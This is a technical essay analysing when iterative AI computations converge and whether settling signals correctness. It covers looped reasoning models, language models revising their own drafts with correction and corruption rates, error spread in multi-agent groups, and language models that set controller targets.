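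A learned energy can have local minima at wrong answers, just as the conflict count does. Chen and colleagues write that "convergence alone does not imply correctness" and add a term to the training loss to bring the two together. They measure the average relative change r of the state over the last few steps and turn it into a score

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ)),

where δ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the score changes around it. With δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.002, for example, a run whose state changes by 0.4% per step scores 0.95, and one whose state changes by 2% scores 0.007. The loss treats p as a prediction that the answer is right. A settled run with a wrong answer is costly, and so is a correct run that keeps moving.

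This adds the missing premise to the training objective. Training can enforce the premise only on the training puzzles, so whether it holds for new ones has to be tested. The model solves 99.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much the extra term contributed. The model also almost always gives valid answers on problems with many solutions, where several different fixed points can all be correct. One such problem is placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

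### Answers that are ready before the state settles

A hidden state can also hold the right answer while it is still moving. Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, u and e, measured from the fixed point, with

u(t+1) = −0.99u(t) and e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + 0.1u(t),

and the readout prints "yes" if 1 + e is positive. By itself, e would shrink a thousandfold in ten steps. But u flips sign at every step and decays by only 1%, and it keeps pushing e back and forth. Starting from u = 1 and e = 0, a thousandfold reduction takes almost 700 steps. Throughout this time e stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so the printed answer is "yes" from the beginning.

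In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) prove that a slow oscillation imposes its decay rate on the rest of the state in this way. They found the effect in HRM and in the looped transformer of *Fixed-Point Reasoners*. When they removed the oscillating component once from the looped transformer's state, close to a correct fixed point, the model settled sooner and gave the same answer. The time saved matched their prediction from the Jacobian at the fixed point.

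Suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised lowered accuracy, so at that stage the movement seems to be part of the computation. Park and Rusch therefore changed what counts as settled. In their own architecture, each position's state is a list of complex numbers, designed so that rotating all the numbers at one position by the same angle does not change the content. The convergence test ignores such rotations, so the raw state may keep rotating after the part that determines the answer has stopped changing. This model matched or beat recent models on sudoku, mazes and Mini-ARC, a set of small visual puzzles.

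### Convergence as a confidence signal

If correct runs settled and wrong runs kept moving, a user could trust a settled answer without being able to check it. Whether this works depends on how the model was trained. Helbling and colleagues provide the most direct test, using Sudoku-Extreme. Their model feeds back its current guess, a probability for every digit in every cell. They measured how well the change in this guess from one pass to the next separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure of separation, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run has changed less than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

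With conventional training, the AUROC was 0.50. The guesses settled on wrong answers, and their error grew with more passes. Helbling and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model received guesses it had made in one pass from a noisy copy of the true solution, but in use it receives guesses built up over many of its own passes. They changed the training so that the guesses came from the model's own longer runs, without changing the architecture or the loss. The share of puzzles solved rose from 32.6% to 99.2%, and the AUROC to 1.00.

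Helbling and colleagues say that convergence is still "not a formal certificate". At a 99.2% solve rate, a test set of 1,000 puzzles contains only about eight failures, so if they computed the AUROC from the final answers, it is based on very few wrong answers.

Equilibrium Reasoners supports the same conclusion. Huang and colleagues show that the average residual and the average error fall together as the number of steps and starts increases. This is weak evidence that the residual can signal confidence, because both quantities improve with more computation and would fall together even if the residual didn't identify which puzzles went wrong. Their comparison of selection rules gives stronger evidence. After training with random starts and noise, choosing the most settled run on each sudoku did at least as well as a majority vote. For the original TRM, it could do worse than the vote, because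 some of the most settled runs had reached wrong answers. They therefore call the rule "not universally valid".

A model can also learn to estimate directly whether its answer is correct. HRM, TRM and Equilibrium Reasoners all have a small output used to decide when to stop, and in Equilibrium Reasoners this output is trained to predict whether the current answer is right. With a limit of 1,024 steps, using it to stop early cut the average number of steps to 59, while accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. Training this output requires problems with known answers, as do the training methods that make convergence informative.

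Even if settling separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on all puzzles, the chance that a settled answer is right depends on how often the model is right. Suppose every correct run settles and a quarter of the wrong ones do too. On puzzles where the model is right 80% of the time, 80 correct and 5 wrong runs out of 100 settle, so a settled answer is right 94% of the time. On harder puzzles where it is right 20% of the time, 20 correct and 20 wrong runs settle, so a settled answer is right only half the time. The settling rates may also change between puzzles, since HRM kept its correct answers on hard sudokus and lost them on trivial ones.

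The two direct tests of the signal, by Helbling and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, both used sudoku, where the signal isn't needed because a short program can quickly check a finished grid against the rules and clues. The signal would be far more useful for questions whose answers are hard to check, but the available evidence from language models is not encouraging. In the small language model that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad used to test re-injection, almost every token converged, yet the model's perplexity was 34, which means it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. In their larger models, the first proposal was already so close to the fixed point that one refinement step, or none, gave the best results. When nearly every prediction settles almost immediately, settling gives almost no information about whether a prediction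 is right.

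## Does a language model that revises its own text converge, and on what?

A program can send a draft back to a language model with an instruction such as "correct any mistakes", take the reply as the new draft, and repeat. The state of this loop is text, so the loop has no derivatives, and the model usually chooses its words partly at random. Some notions of stability still apply, while others depend on how one measures the distance between two texts.

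### Stability when the state is text

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next word. If drafts also have a maximum length, each revision applies a deterministic map on a finite set of drafts. Some draft must eventually recur, and everything after it repeats, so every greedy loop ends in a fixed point or a cycle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), four models rephrased sentences up to 50 times, and the greedy loops usually reached a fixed point or a cycle within a few rounds. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

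With random sampling, a draft determines only the probability of each possible next draft. If each revision depends only on the latest draft, the process is a Markov chain. The equivalent of a fixed point is then a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over drafts that a round of revision leaves unchanged.

Convergence to a stationary distribution requires only a distance between probability distributions, not one between texts. A common choice is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. Suppose that, for any two current drafts, the distributions of the next draft overlap by at least some δ > 0. Each round of revision is then a contraction that multiplies this distance by at most 1 − δ, so there is exactly one stationary distribution, and the distribution of drafts approaches it from every starting draft. The speed of approach is called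 the rate of mixing.

In practice the overlap may be zero. Many systems sample only from the most probable words, so the loop may be unable to reach some drafts from others. Geng and colleagues point out that the loop may then lack a single stationary distribution, or may be periodic. Mixing can also be extremely slow. Sana and Wolf (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied models that repeatedly mask one word of a text and fill it in again. The mixing time grows no faster than n log n for a text of n words if the sampling is random enough and the words influence each other only weakly. But if the sampling is close to greedy and the model strongly prefers certain words, the process takes exponentially long to leave a group of similar texts.

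Lyapunov's definition of stability needs a distance between drafts. Edit distance counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, so two different drafts are always at least 1 apart. Every fixed point of a greedy loop is then trivially asymptotically stable, because the only draft within δ = ½ of the fixed point is the fixed point itself. It is more useful to ask whether the loop returns to the fixed point after a change of a given size, such as one word.

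Edit distance also ignores meaning. Inserting "not" can reverse what a sentence means but changes only a few characters. Researchers therefore often compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Whether a text is judged to have converged then depends on the embedding used and on how similar two drafts must be to count as the same.

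### A model with two states

To study correctness, one can ignore the wording and record only whether each draft is right or wrong. Suppose that in every round the model corrects a wrong answer with probability p and spoils a right one with probability q. If a(t) is the share of right answers after t rounds, then

a(t+1) = (1 − q)a(t) + p(1 − a(t)) = p + (1 − p − q)a(t).

Setting a(t+1) = a(t) gives the fixed point p/(p + q). Subtracting it from both sides gives

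a(t) − p/(p + q) = (1 − p − q)ᵗ (a(0) − p/(p + q)).

So accuracy tends to p/(p + q) from any start, and the gap shrinks by the factor |1 − p − q| per round. (The exceptions are p = q = 0, when nothing changes, and p = q = 1, when every answer flips in every round.) With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the limit is 75% and the factor is 0.6. If we swap the two probabilities, the factor is still 0.6 but the limit is 25%:

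| Round | p = 0.3, q = 0.1, from 0% | The same, from 100% | p = 0.1, q = 0.3, from 0% | The same, from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 84.0 | 16.0 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 24.8 | 25.5 |

Multiplying p and q by the same factor changes the speed of convergence but not the limit, so we cannot infer correctness from the speed.

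Only the accuracy settles, not the answers. At the 75% limit, each round still spoils 7.5% of all answers and corrects another 7.5%.

Revision improves accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below p/(p + q), where p is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and q is the share of right answers it spoils. This condition is hard to meet for a model that is already good. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes it for one round as p > q·a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before revision. At 75% accuracy, p must be more than 3 times q, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A model that starts at 95% and spoils 2% of its right answers must correct over 38% of its wrong ones to improve. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

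Recent models can still improve their answers by reviewing them. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether recommendations based on a faulty simulator were still valid, then reviewed their own judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 judgments and made 10 new errors, a net gain of 21. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of 2.

### Does accuracy follow the formula?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula in different notation. They estimated p and q from a single round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. In each round, the model received only the question and its previous answer. The tests covered eight models and eight data sets, though not every combination.

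They also set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% by choosing which first answers it received. All six runs converged to the same final accuracy. But the prompt did affect the result. When they asked "Are you sure?" on school maths problems, accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting value.

Yang and colleagues argue that p and q stay fixed for a given question because the model is given only its latest answer. This makes the sequence of drafts a Markov chain, but the sequence of "right" and "wrong" labels may not be one. For example, one wrong draft may contain a slip in the last line while another rests on a misreading of the question, and the model may be far more likely to correct the slip. The two-state model is exact for a question only if all wrong drafts are equally likely to be corrected and all right drafts are equally likely to be made wrong.

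The rates also differ between questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and the model starts with half of each right. In each round, it corrects half of its wrong answers to easy questions and keeps all the right ones. On hard questions, it corrects no wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones. Over the whole test, p is 0.25 and q is 0.05 in the first round, so the formula predicts that accuracy will approach 83%. It actually approaches 50%, because the model ends up with every easy question right and every hard one wrong. After five rounds, the predicted accuracy is 78% and the true accuracy is 64%.

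A five-round test would reveal a difference that large, so the close fit is evidence that the average rates changed little in these experiments. The runs from different starting accuracies are weaker evidence, because even if every question has its own p and q, both above zero, each question and the average still have limits that don't depend on the starting accuracy.

Other experiments did find that these rates changed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors by the third round, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected about 20% in the first round and no more after that. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Once a model has corrected its easy mistakes, p is lower for those that remain. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) instead found a change in q, the rate at which models spoil right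 answers, which rose as revisions accumulated when the models wrote free-form answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, treat the two states as a deliberate simplification. They predicted the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on five maths benchmarks, with an average error of 2.88 percentage points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three of the benchmarks, so it averaged about seven points on the other two. Estimates of p and q for single questions were too unstable to use, so they averaged p and q over each data set.

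Part of this agreement may be automatic. Wang and colleagues define the limit using rates observed while running the loop on a data set. Suppose a run contains R right drafts and W wrong ones, and accuracy has levelled off, so that about n wrong drafts were corrected and about n right ones were spoiled. Then p = n/W and q = n/R, so p/(p + q) equals R/(R + W), which is the run's average accuracy whether or not the Markov assumption holds. The agreement tests the prediction only if the rates come from different runs or from the first few rounds.

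Their rule is to revise when the starting accuracy is below p/(p + q) + σ, where σ is an allowance for modelling error. A positive σ raises the threshold, which leads to more revision in doubtful cases, so it does not protect against spoiling good answers.

### Eighty rounds on hard problems

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, assume a separate p and q for each problem and run the loop for much longer. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter model checked its solution and then wrote a new one, whatever the check had concluded. They applied this to nine problems from a mathematics competition, the AIME, that the model could not solve by majority vote over 128 separate attempts. They ran 64 loops of 80 rounds on each problem and took a majority vote over the last ten rounds of all the loops:

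| Problem | Right in one attempt (%) | Right in the last ten rounds (%) | Majority vote right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral hexagon | 18.1 | 80.2 | yes |
| Tangent circles | 6.3 | 65.3 | yes |
| Rational sequence | 7.5 | 40.2 | yes |
| Regions of a disk | 7.5 | 20.0 | yes |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0.0 | 25.2 | yes |
| Function with two minima | 3.8 | 6.3 | no |
| Rectangles in a dodecagon | 0.6 | 0.2 | no |
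| Sums of cubes | 0.6 | 0.0 | no |
| Intersecting graphs | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |

If the loop had reached its limit, an 80% share of right answers would mean that p is four times q, and a 20% share would mean that q is four times p. Results on the pentagon problem were still improving after 80 rounds, so the loop had not yet reached its limit there. The vote still succeeds at a 20% share because the wrong answers are scattered, which leaves the right answer as the most common one.

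Liu and colleagues say that convergence to a correct solution is guaranteed if p is even slightly larger than q. In their model, that condition implies only that the answer is right more than half the time in the long run. This is enough for a vote over many loops but not for trusting a single one. The curves have the expected shape, but this is weaker evidence for the model than a comparison with measured values of p and q would be. For the last problem in the table, p was apparently close to zero, so no number of rounds would help. Across all 60 competition problems, revision raised average accuracy from 82.8% to 89.3% for 2024 and from 74.4% to 83.4% for 2025.

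### Loops that settle on a wording

Several experiments measured how far the text moves rather than how often it is right. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model one sentence about the power of music and ran two loops of 50 rounds. The model was told to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning in one loop, and to summarise it and negate its main idea in the other. Tacheny compared embeddings on a similarity scale adjusted to match human judgments, where 1 means the same meaning.

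In the paraphrase loop, each sentence had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 to the previous one, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. In the negation loop, similarity between successive sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. The same model can therefore settle or keep changing depending on its instruction. The number of clusters in the paraphrase loop depended on how far a cluster was allowed to spread, with five under a strict limit, two under a looser one, and one under the loosest. Tacheny did not check correctness and used only one starting sentence, so the results can't show how common either behaviour is.

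Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. They divided the edit distance between successive versions by the length of the longer one. With ordinary sampling, this relative change closely followed

0.0585·exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

so the part above the floor of 0.7% shrank by about 60% per round. The instructions encouraged this, because they told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal.

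Wu and colleagues count a run as reaching an exact fixed point when the model returns a text unchanged. With ordinary sampling, 94% of runs reached one, but only 56% had no change in the last round. These are not fixed points in the strict sense, because a text that comes back unchanged once may still change later. At temperature 0, which is meant to make the output deterministic, the model returned a text unchanged at some point in all 50 runs, after 2.6 rounds on average. But in 8% of those runs the text changed again in the last round, which is impossible for a deterministic map, so some randomness must have remained.

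To check correctness, they had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare versions of ten abstracts. It preferred the final version every time and found no loss of technical meaning. This is some evidence that the revisions did no harm, but not that the abstracts were true, because they had instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number, which would include any that were wrong.

### Repeated bug-fixing

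Programs are a better test because one can run them. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B to fix bugs in C++ programs, some of which had none. The programs were 40 submissions to each of 20 competition problems. The models saw only the current program, and the researchers checked every version against hidden tests, about 23 per problem. In some runs the model replaced one passage per round, and in others it rewrote the whole file. With random sampling, the loops ran for up to 100 rounds and gave these rates:

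| Model and kind of edit | p and q, starting from correct programs | Implied limit | p and q, starting from incorrect programs | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage | 0.020, 0.216 | 8% | 0.007, 0.187 | 4% |
| Gemini, whole file | 0.003, 0.015 | 17% | 0.004, 0.005 | 44% |
| Qwen, one passage | 0.005, 0.190 | 3% | 0.000, 0.391 | 0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 0.008, 0.016 | 33% | 0.001, 0.003 | 25% |

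The limits in the table follow from p/(p + q), and those for whole-file rewrites are rough because the rates are so small. In every row q is larger than p, so most programs end up broken. Editing one passage at a time converges much faster than rewriting whole files. By the formula, if Gemini starts from correct programs, its accuracy gets halfway to its limit in about three rounds of passage edits, compared with about 38 rounds of whole-file rewrites.

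If the two-state model were exact, the rates within a row would not depend on the starting program, but some clearly do. When Gemini edited one passage at a time, it repaired broken programs almost three times as often if they had once been correct, probably because a program it has just broken is only an edit or two away from working. The submissions that were incorrect to begin with may also have contained harder bugs.

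Under greedy decoding, many revision loops ended in cycles, especially with single-passage edits. In one, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round. Both times, it gave reasons against the version it was inserting. Some cycles alternated between a program that passed the tests and one that failed.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that tracks whether the model treats a program as buggy. Pushing the activations the opposite way stopped the edits completely. This made the loop perfectly stable but useless, since it damaged no correct programs and repaired no incorrect ones (p = q = 0).

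Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and neither could run the programs or see its earlier edits. A current coding agent that can do both could have very different rates. Reitich stresses that p and q describe the whole set-up, not the model alone. In one of Reitich's experiments, adding a file to the prompt raised the number of working programs that a revision broke from 28 to 100 out of 357.

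### What an external check changes

Suppose a reliable test examines each draft, and the program keeps any draft that passes. Right answers can no longer be spoiled, so q = 0 and

a(t) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ(1 − a(0)).

Accuracy now tends to 100% for every question with p above zero. With p = 0.3 and a starting accuracy of 50%, it reaches 92% after five rounds and 99% after ten. The right answers form a set that the loop can't leave, much like the certified regions of earlier sections. Yang and colleagues confirmed this for Llama3-8B by no longer revising an answer once it was correct.

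Reitich gives an example from earlier experiments with GPT-4 on 200 school maths problems. One round of unaided revision lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183. When the researchers used the known solutions to leave right answers alone, the number rose to 195. This made q zero, so the model must have corrected four of its nine errors. For unaided revision, p can't be calculated from the totals, because the model could have corrected no errors and spoiled 8 right answers, corrected all nine and spoiled 17, or done anything in between.

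Telling a model only that its answer is wrong does not necessarily raise p. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), two models corrected only about 17% of their wrong answers to a multiple-choice test, even with guidance based on the known answers. A random new guess would have been right 33% of the time. Detailed feedback can also leave many errors uncorrected. In *CCTU* (2026), models received feedback on how they had broken the rules of a task that required software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors and OpenAI's o3 only 19%.

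An unreliable test brings back wrong endings, because the loop stops on any wrong draft that passes. Suppose a right draft always passes and a wrong one passes with probability f. Of the answers that are wrong at first, the share that ends up right is

(1 − f)p/(f + (1 − f)p).

With f = 0.05, this is 85% for p = 0.3 but 28% for p = 0.02, so the same test can be good enough for easy problems and misleading for hard ones.

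Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a loop that stops when the model has approved its own solution five times in a row. If the model approves a wrong solution with probability 0.7 each time, the loop accepts that solution with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the probability of acceptance is at least the probability that a revision repairs the solution, a loop that starts from a wrong solution ends with a right one at most half the time. They also tested a version that gives up after ten failed checks in a row. It solved two of the nine hard problems, compared with five for the loop that did not use the model's verdicts. Giving up too early did more harm than accepting wrong solutions.

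A formal proof checker brings f close to zero, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Program tests are weaker because they cover only the inputs somebody chose. Even with a proof checker, someone must check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because a loop can converge on a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

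## What do stability bounds say about groups of language models and models inside control loops?

When several language models read each other's drafts, one model can build on another's mistake. A language model can also choose the settings of a machine's controller, so its mistakes can affect the machine's behavior. Several works from 2026 apply stability theory to these systems. Their results depend on how strongly an error in one part affects the others, but few of the works have measured this.

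### The coupling matrix

A common model gives each agent (a language model with a role in the group) a single number for its error:

e(t+1) = Pe(t) + w(t).

Here e(t) lists the agents' errors in round t, the entry Pᵢⱼ of the coupling matrix is the share of agent j's error that agent i adopts, and w(t) lists the new error each agent adds. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) uses this form and measures an agent's error as the share of unsupported claims in its output. If the spectral radius of P is below 1 and w stays constant, the errors converge to (I − P)⁻¹w, which is zero only if w is zero.

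Suppose ten agents form a chain, and each one passes on all the error it receives and adds one unit. P then has ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are 0 and its spectral radius is 0. Yet the error grows by one unit at each agent, and the last agent ends up with ten. Suppose instead that each agent takes on half the average error of the other nine and adds one unit. The spectral radius is higher, at 0.5, but every agent settles at two units.

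A spectral radius of 0 implies that any single disturbance in the chain disappears within ten rounds, once it has passed the last agent. The radius doesn't measure how much new error from all the other agents accumulates at the last one.

Row sums are more useful here. If P has no negative entries, each of its rows sums to at most r < 1, and each agent adds at most one unit of error, then errors that start below 1/(1 − r) stay below it. The chain has r = 1, so this gives no limit, and the last agent's error grows with the length of the chain. If each agent passes on 90% of its error, the limit is 10 for a chain of any length, and the tenth agent's error is about 6.5.

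Jamshidi instead bounds the length of e(t) by its initial length times the spectral radius to the power t. This bound leaves out the fresh error. Even without fresh error, it fails for the chain. It implies that all error vanishes after one round, but the first agent's error has only moved to the second agent.

Jamshidi also ran groups of six agents, built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for five rounds on 1,317 factual questions. The table covers runs under attack, such as by planting false claims. The reproduction number is the average row sum of P, and a value below 1 is supposed to mean that errors decay. Amplification is the error in the last round divided by the error in the first.

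| Wiring | Defence | Reproduction number | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | no | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Ring | yes | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Every agent linked to every other | no | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| Every agent linked to every other | yes | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| A few highly connected hubs | no | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| A few highly connected hubs | yes | 0.92 | 1.12 |

The reproduction number ranks the six set-ups in almost the same order as the amplification does, but the threshold of 1 doesn't reliably predict whether errors grow. Errors grew in three of the four set-ups with a number below 1. Newly introduced errors could explain this. In the chain of ten agents, for example, the average row sum is 0.9, but the total error rises from 10 units in the first round to 55 in the tenth.

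Jamshidi calculates the entries of P from an assumed formula rather than measuring them. The formula gives the probability that one agent adopts another's claim, based on the claim's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents and their places in the network. In the defended system, the program uses this probability to decide at random whether to show one agent's output to another. The probability therefore describes what an agent gets to read, which may differ from what it repeats.

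### Chain, star and mesh

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether it is possible to predict which groups make large errors solely from how their agents are connected. The agents, all copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to update a number, a label and a level correctly over 12 steps. In the chain, one agent carried out each step. In the star, four agents made proposals at each step and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents criticised each other's proposals and then voted.

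They took P from the wiring, scaled so that each nonempty row adds up to 1, and computed

M = (I − 0.9P)⁻¹,

which adds up influence along paths of every length and discounts each further link by a tenth. They expected a larger spectral radius of M to mean more error. Over 100 trials per pattern, the averages were:

| Pattern | Spectral radius of M | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 |
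| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 |

Parks and Alharthi report a rank correlation of −1, which means a complete reversal. But the star and the mesh have the same spectral radius, so only the chain is in the wrong place, and the correlation is about −0.87 after accounting for the tie. The errors of the star and the mesh are also too close to rank, since they differ by 57 with a standard error of about 134. Even without ties, two random rankings of three items are identical or exactly reversed one time in three, and Parks and Alharthi themselves say that three ranks have essentially no statistical power.

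The chain's large error is well established, but one could hardly have predicted it from the spectral radius. With this scaling, every wiring in which each agent passes messages on to some other agent has a spectral radius of exactly 10, and every wiring without a loop has a value of 1. A good star and a bad mesh therefore get the same value.

Parks and Alharthi explain the result by averaging. If each agent adds independent random error, averaging four proposals halves that error, so the chain should have twice the error of the others. The measured ratios were 1.7 and 1.8. This explanation also means that the chain had a disadvantage unrelated to its wiring, because it used one model call per step while the other patterns used at least four. Their corrected measure roughly halves the spectral radius for the star and the mesh, which gives about 5 for each and 1 for the chain. Contrary to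 what they say, the corrected measure still ranks the chain as the safest.

The condition number of M (the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor) did better. It ranked the three patterns in the same order as their sensitivity to a change of 15 in the starting number. But only the star was clearly different, because the chain and the mesh differed by less than the standard error.

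### A threshold for spreading errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow a model from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted a particular false claim. In each round, an agent drops the claim with probability δ, and each neighbour that holds it passes it on with probability β. While few agents hold the claim,

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)s(t),

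where A has a 1 for every link and 0 elsewhere. The claim should therefore spread if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A.

Here A comes from the wiring, but Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the behaviour of real models. They ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per wiring. Three of their four wirings gave:

| Wiring | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) | Share of agents reached |
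|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

For the one-way chain, the spectral radius of A is 0, so the criterion predicts that the claim won't spread, but the claim reached 92% of the agents. The full model fits this case well. The error comes from reducing the model to a single eigenvalue, as in the example with ten agents.

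The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each curve was fitted to only four points with two free parameters. The agents were passing on a random codeword, and Xie and colleagues counted an agent as reached if the codeword appeared in its output. Copying a codeword is different from believing a false claim, which an agent might recognise as false. When they fitted the same model to runs with planted false claims, the typical error rose from 3–7 percentage points to about 17.

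Where an error starts can matter more than the threshold. In the framework LangGraph, a false notice given to the supervising agent reached every agent, while one given to a worker reached 9.7%. In CrewAI, another framework with a supervisor, the notices reached 100% and 15.9%. The spectral radius is the same whichever agent receives the notice. The corresponding eigenvector gives the supervisor 1.7 times as much weight as a worker in a star of four agents, far less than the measured ratios of about 10 and 6. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic for early analysis, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor".

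### Correction that arrives late

Groups of agents often include a verifier that checks claims against evidence. By the time its correction arrives, the other agents may have moved on. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asks when such a delay makes the group unstable. If influence between agents is mutual and equally strong both ways, his network model splits into separate equations of the form

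x(t+1) = ax(t) − βx(t−d) + c.

Here x is a combination of the agents' errors, a describes how slowly x would fade without the verifier, β is the strength of the correction, d is the delay in rounds, and c is a constant contribution from faulty agents.

When a is close to 1, the equation is stable only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). This limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two, 0.445 for three and 0.285 for five. For example, suppose the delay is two rounds, a = 1, there is no push, and the error has been 1 for some time. If β = 0.5, the error swings down to −0.75, then up to 0.56, and dies out. If β = 0.7, it swings to −1.31, then to 1.56, and keeps growing, because the verifier is still correcting an error that the group no longer has.

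Even a stable group usually ends up with an error. Itkin writes that the stable equilibrium "is generally biased away from truth". With a = 1, the equation settles where βx = c, so a push of c = 0.1 and a correction of β = 0.5 leave an error of 0.2. A stronger correction would reduce the error, but with a delay of two rounds β must stay below 0.618 for the group to remain stable, so the error stays above about 0.16.

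This model assumes its network, and the experiments don't identify it. In one experiment, six models estimated numerical quantities, while a program outside the models computed the delayed correction from the true answer and told them to follow it. At a strength of 0.5, which in theory is stable without delay and unstable with a delay of five rounds, between 58% and 100% of the delayed runs overshot the truth in both directions, compared with at most 4% of the undelayed runs. This shows that models can pass on a correction rule they are given, but it doesn't show that a verifier working in words follows such a rule.

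In a larger experiment, closer to ordinary fact-checking, three agents answered 400 factual questions in the presence of four fixed wrong answers, with verification either immediate or five rounds late. The agents declined to answer so often that it is unclear whether the delay made their errors more or less variable. For the 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, the verifier had the reference answer, but about 8% of the agents' answers in the second half of the runs still contradicted it, with or without the delay.

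In his September revision, Itkin also withdraws his earlier interpretation of an instability test, which had counted a high but constant error as unstable. In this model, a stable group with a persistent push would show a constant error.

None of these four works measured the coupling matrix link by link. One could do so by planting an error in one agent's message and counting how often it appears in every other agent's next output, compared with runs without the planted error. Ten agents have 90 possible links, and 20 runs would give each estimated probability a standard error of up to 0.11. The matrix might also change with the task, since an agent that repeats a wrong date may still notice a wrong sum.

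### A language model that sets the controller's targets

In a control loop, a language model is usually too slow to act as the controller itself. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey published in September, describe an arrangement in which an ordinary controller acts every few milliseconds and a language model adjusts its targets, limits or other settings every few seconds or minutes. They write the model's choice as

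θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the controller's output changes by at most L per unit of θ, the error disturbs the control input by at most L‖δ‖. An input-to-state stable loop then stays within some distance of where it should be, and this distance depends on the size of the error.

For example, suppose the inner loop is x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + 0.3r, where r is a target chosen by the model. If r is always within 2 of the right target, x ends up within 2 of it too. If the model confuses two rooms and picks a target that is off by 50, the loop converges to the wrong target just as reliably.

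Du and Chan assume a probabilistic bound on δ, under which errors larger than ε occur with at most some probability that depends on ε. Such a bound still allows large errors over a long run. If 1% of calls produce a large error and the calls are independent, 1,000 calls produce about ten, in less than 17 hours at one call per minute. Du and Chan call their stability result "a design template, not a theorem" and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

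Someone therefore has to establish the bound for each system. Du and Chan suggest conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to choose a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains more than one option, the model can request help. But the usual guarantee assumes new cases resemble the past ones, and in a closed loop the model's outputs affect which cases come next.

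An engineer can also limit the error without trusting the model, by accepting only settings in a range proved safe. The error then cannot exceed the width of the range. This limits the harm the model's choices can do, but doesn't make them good choices.

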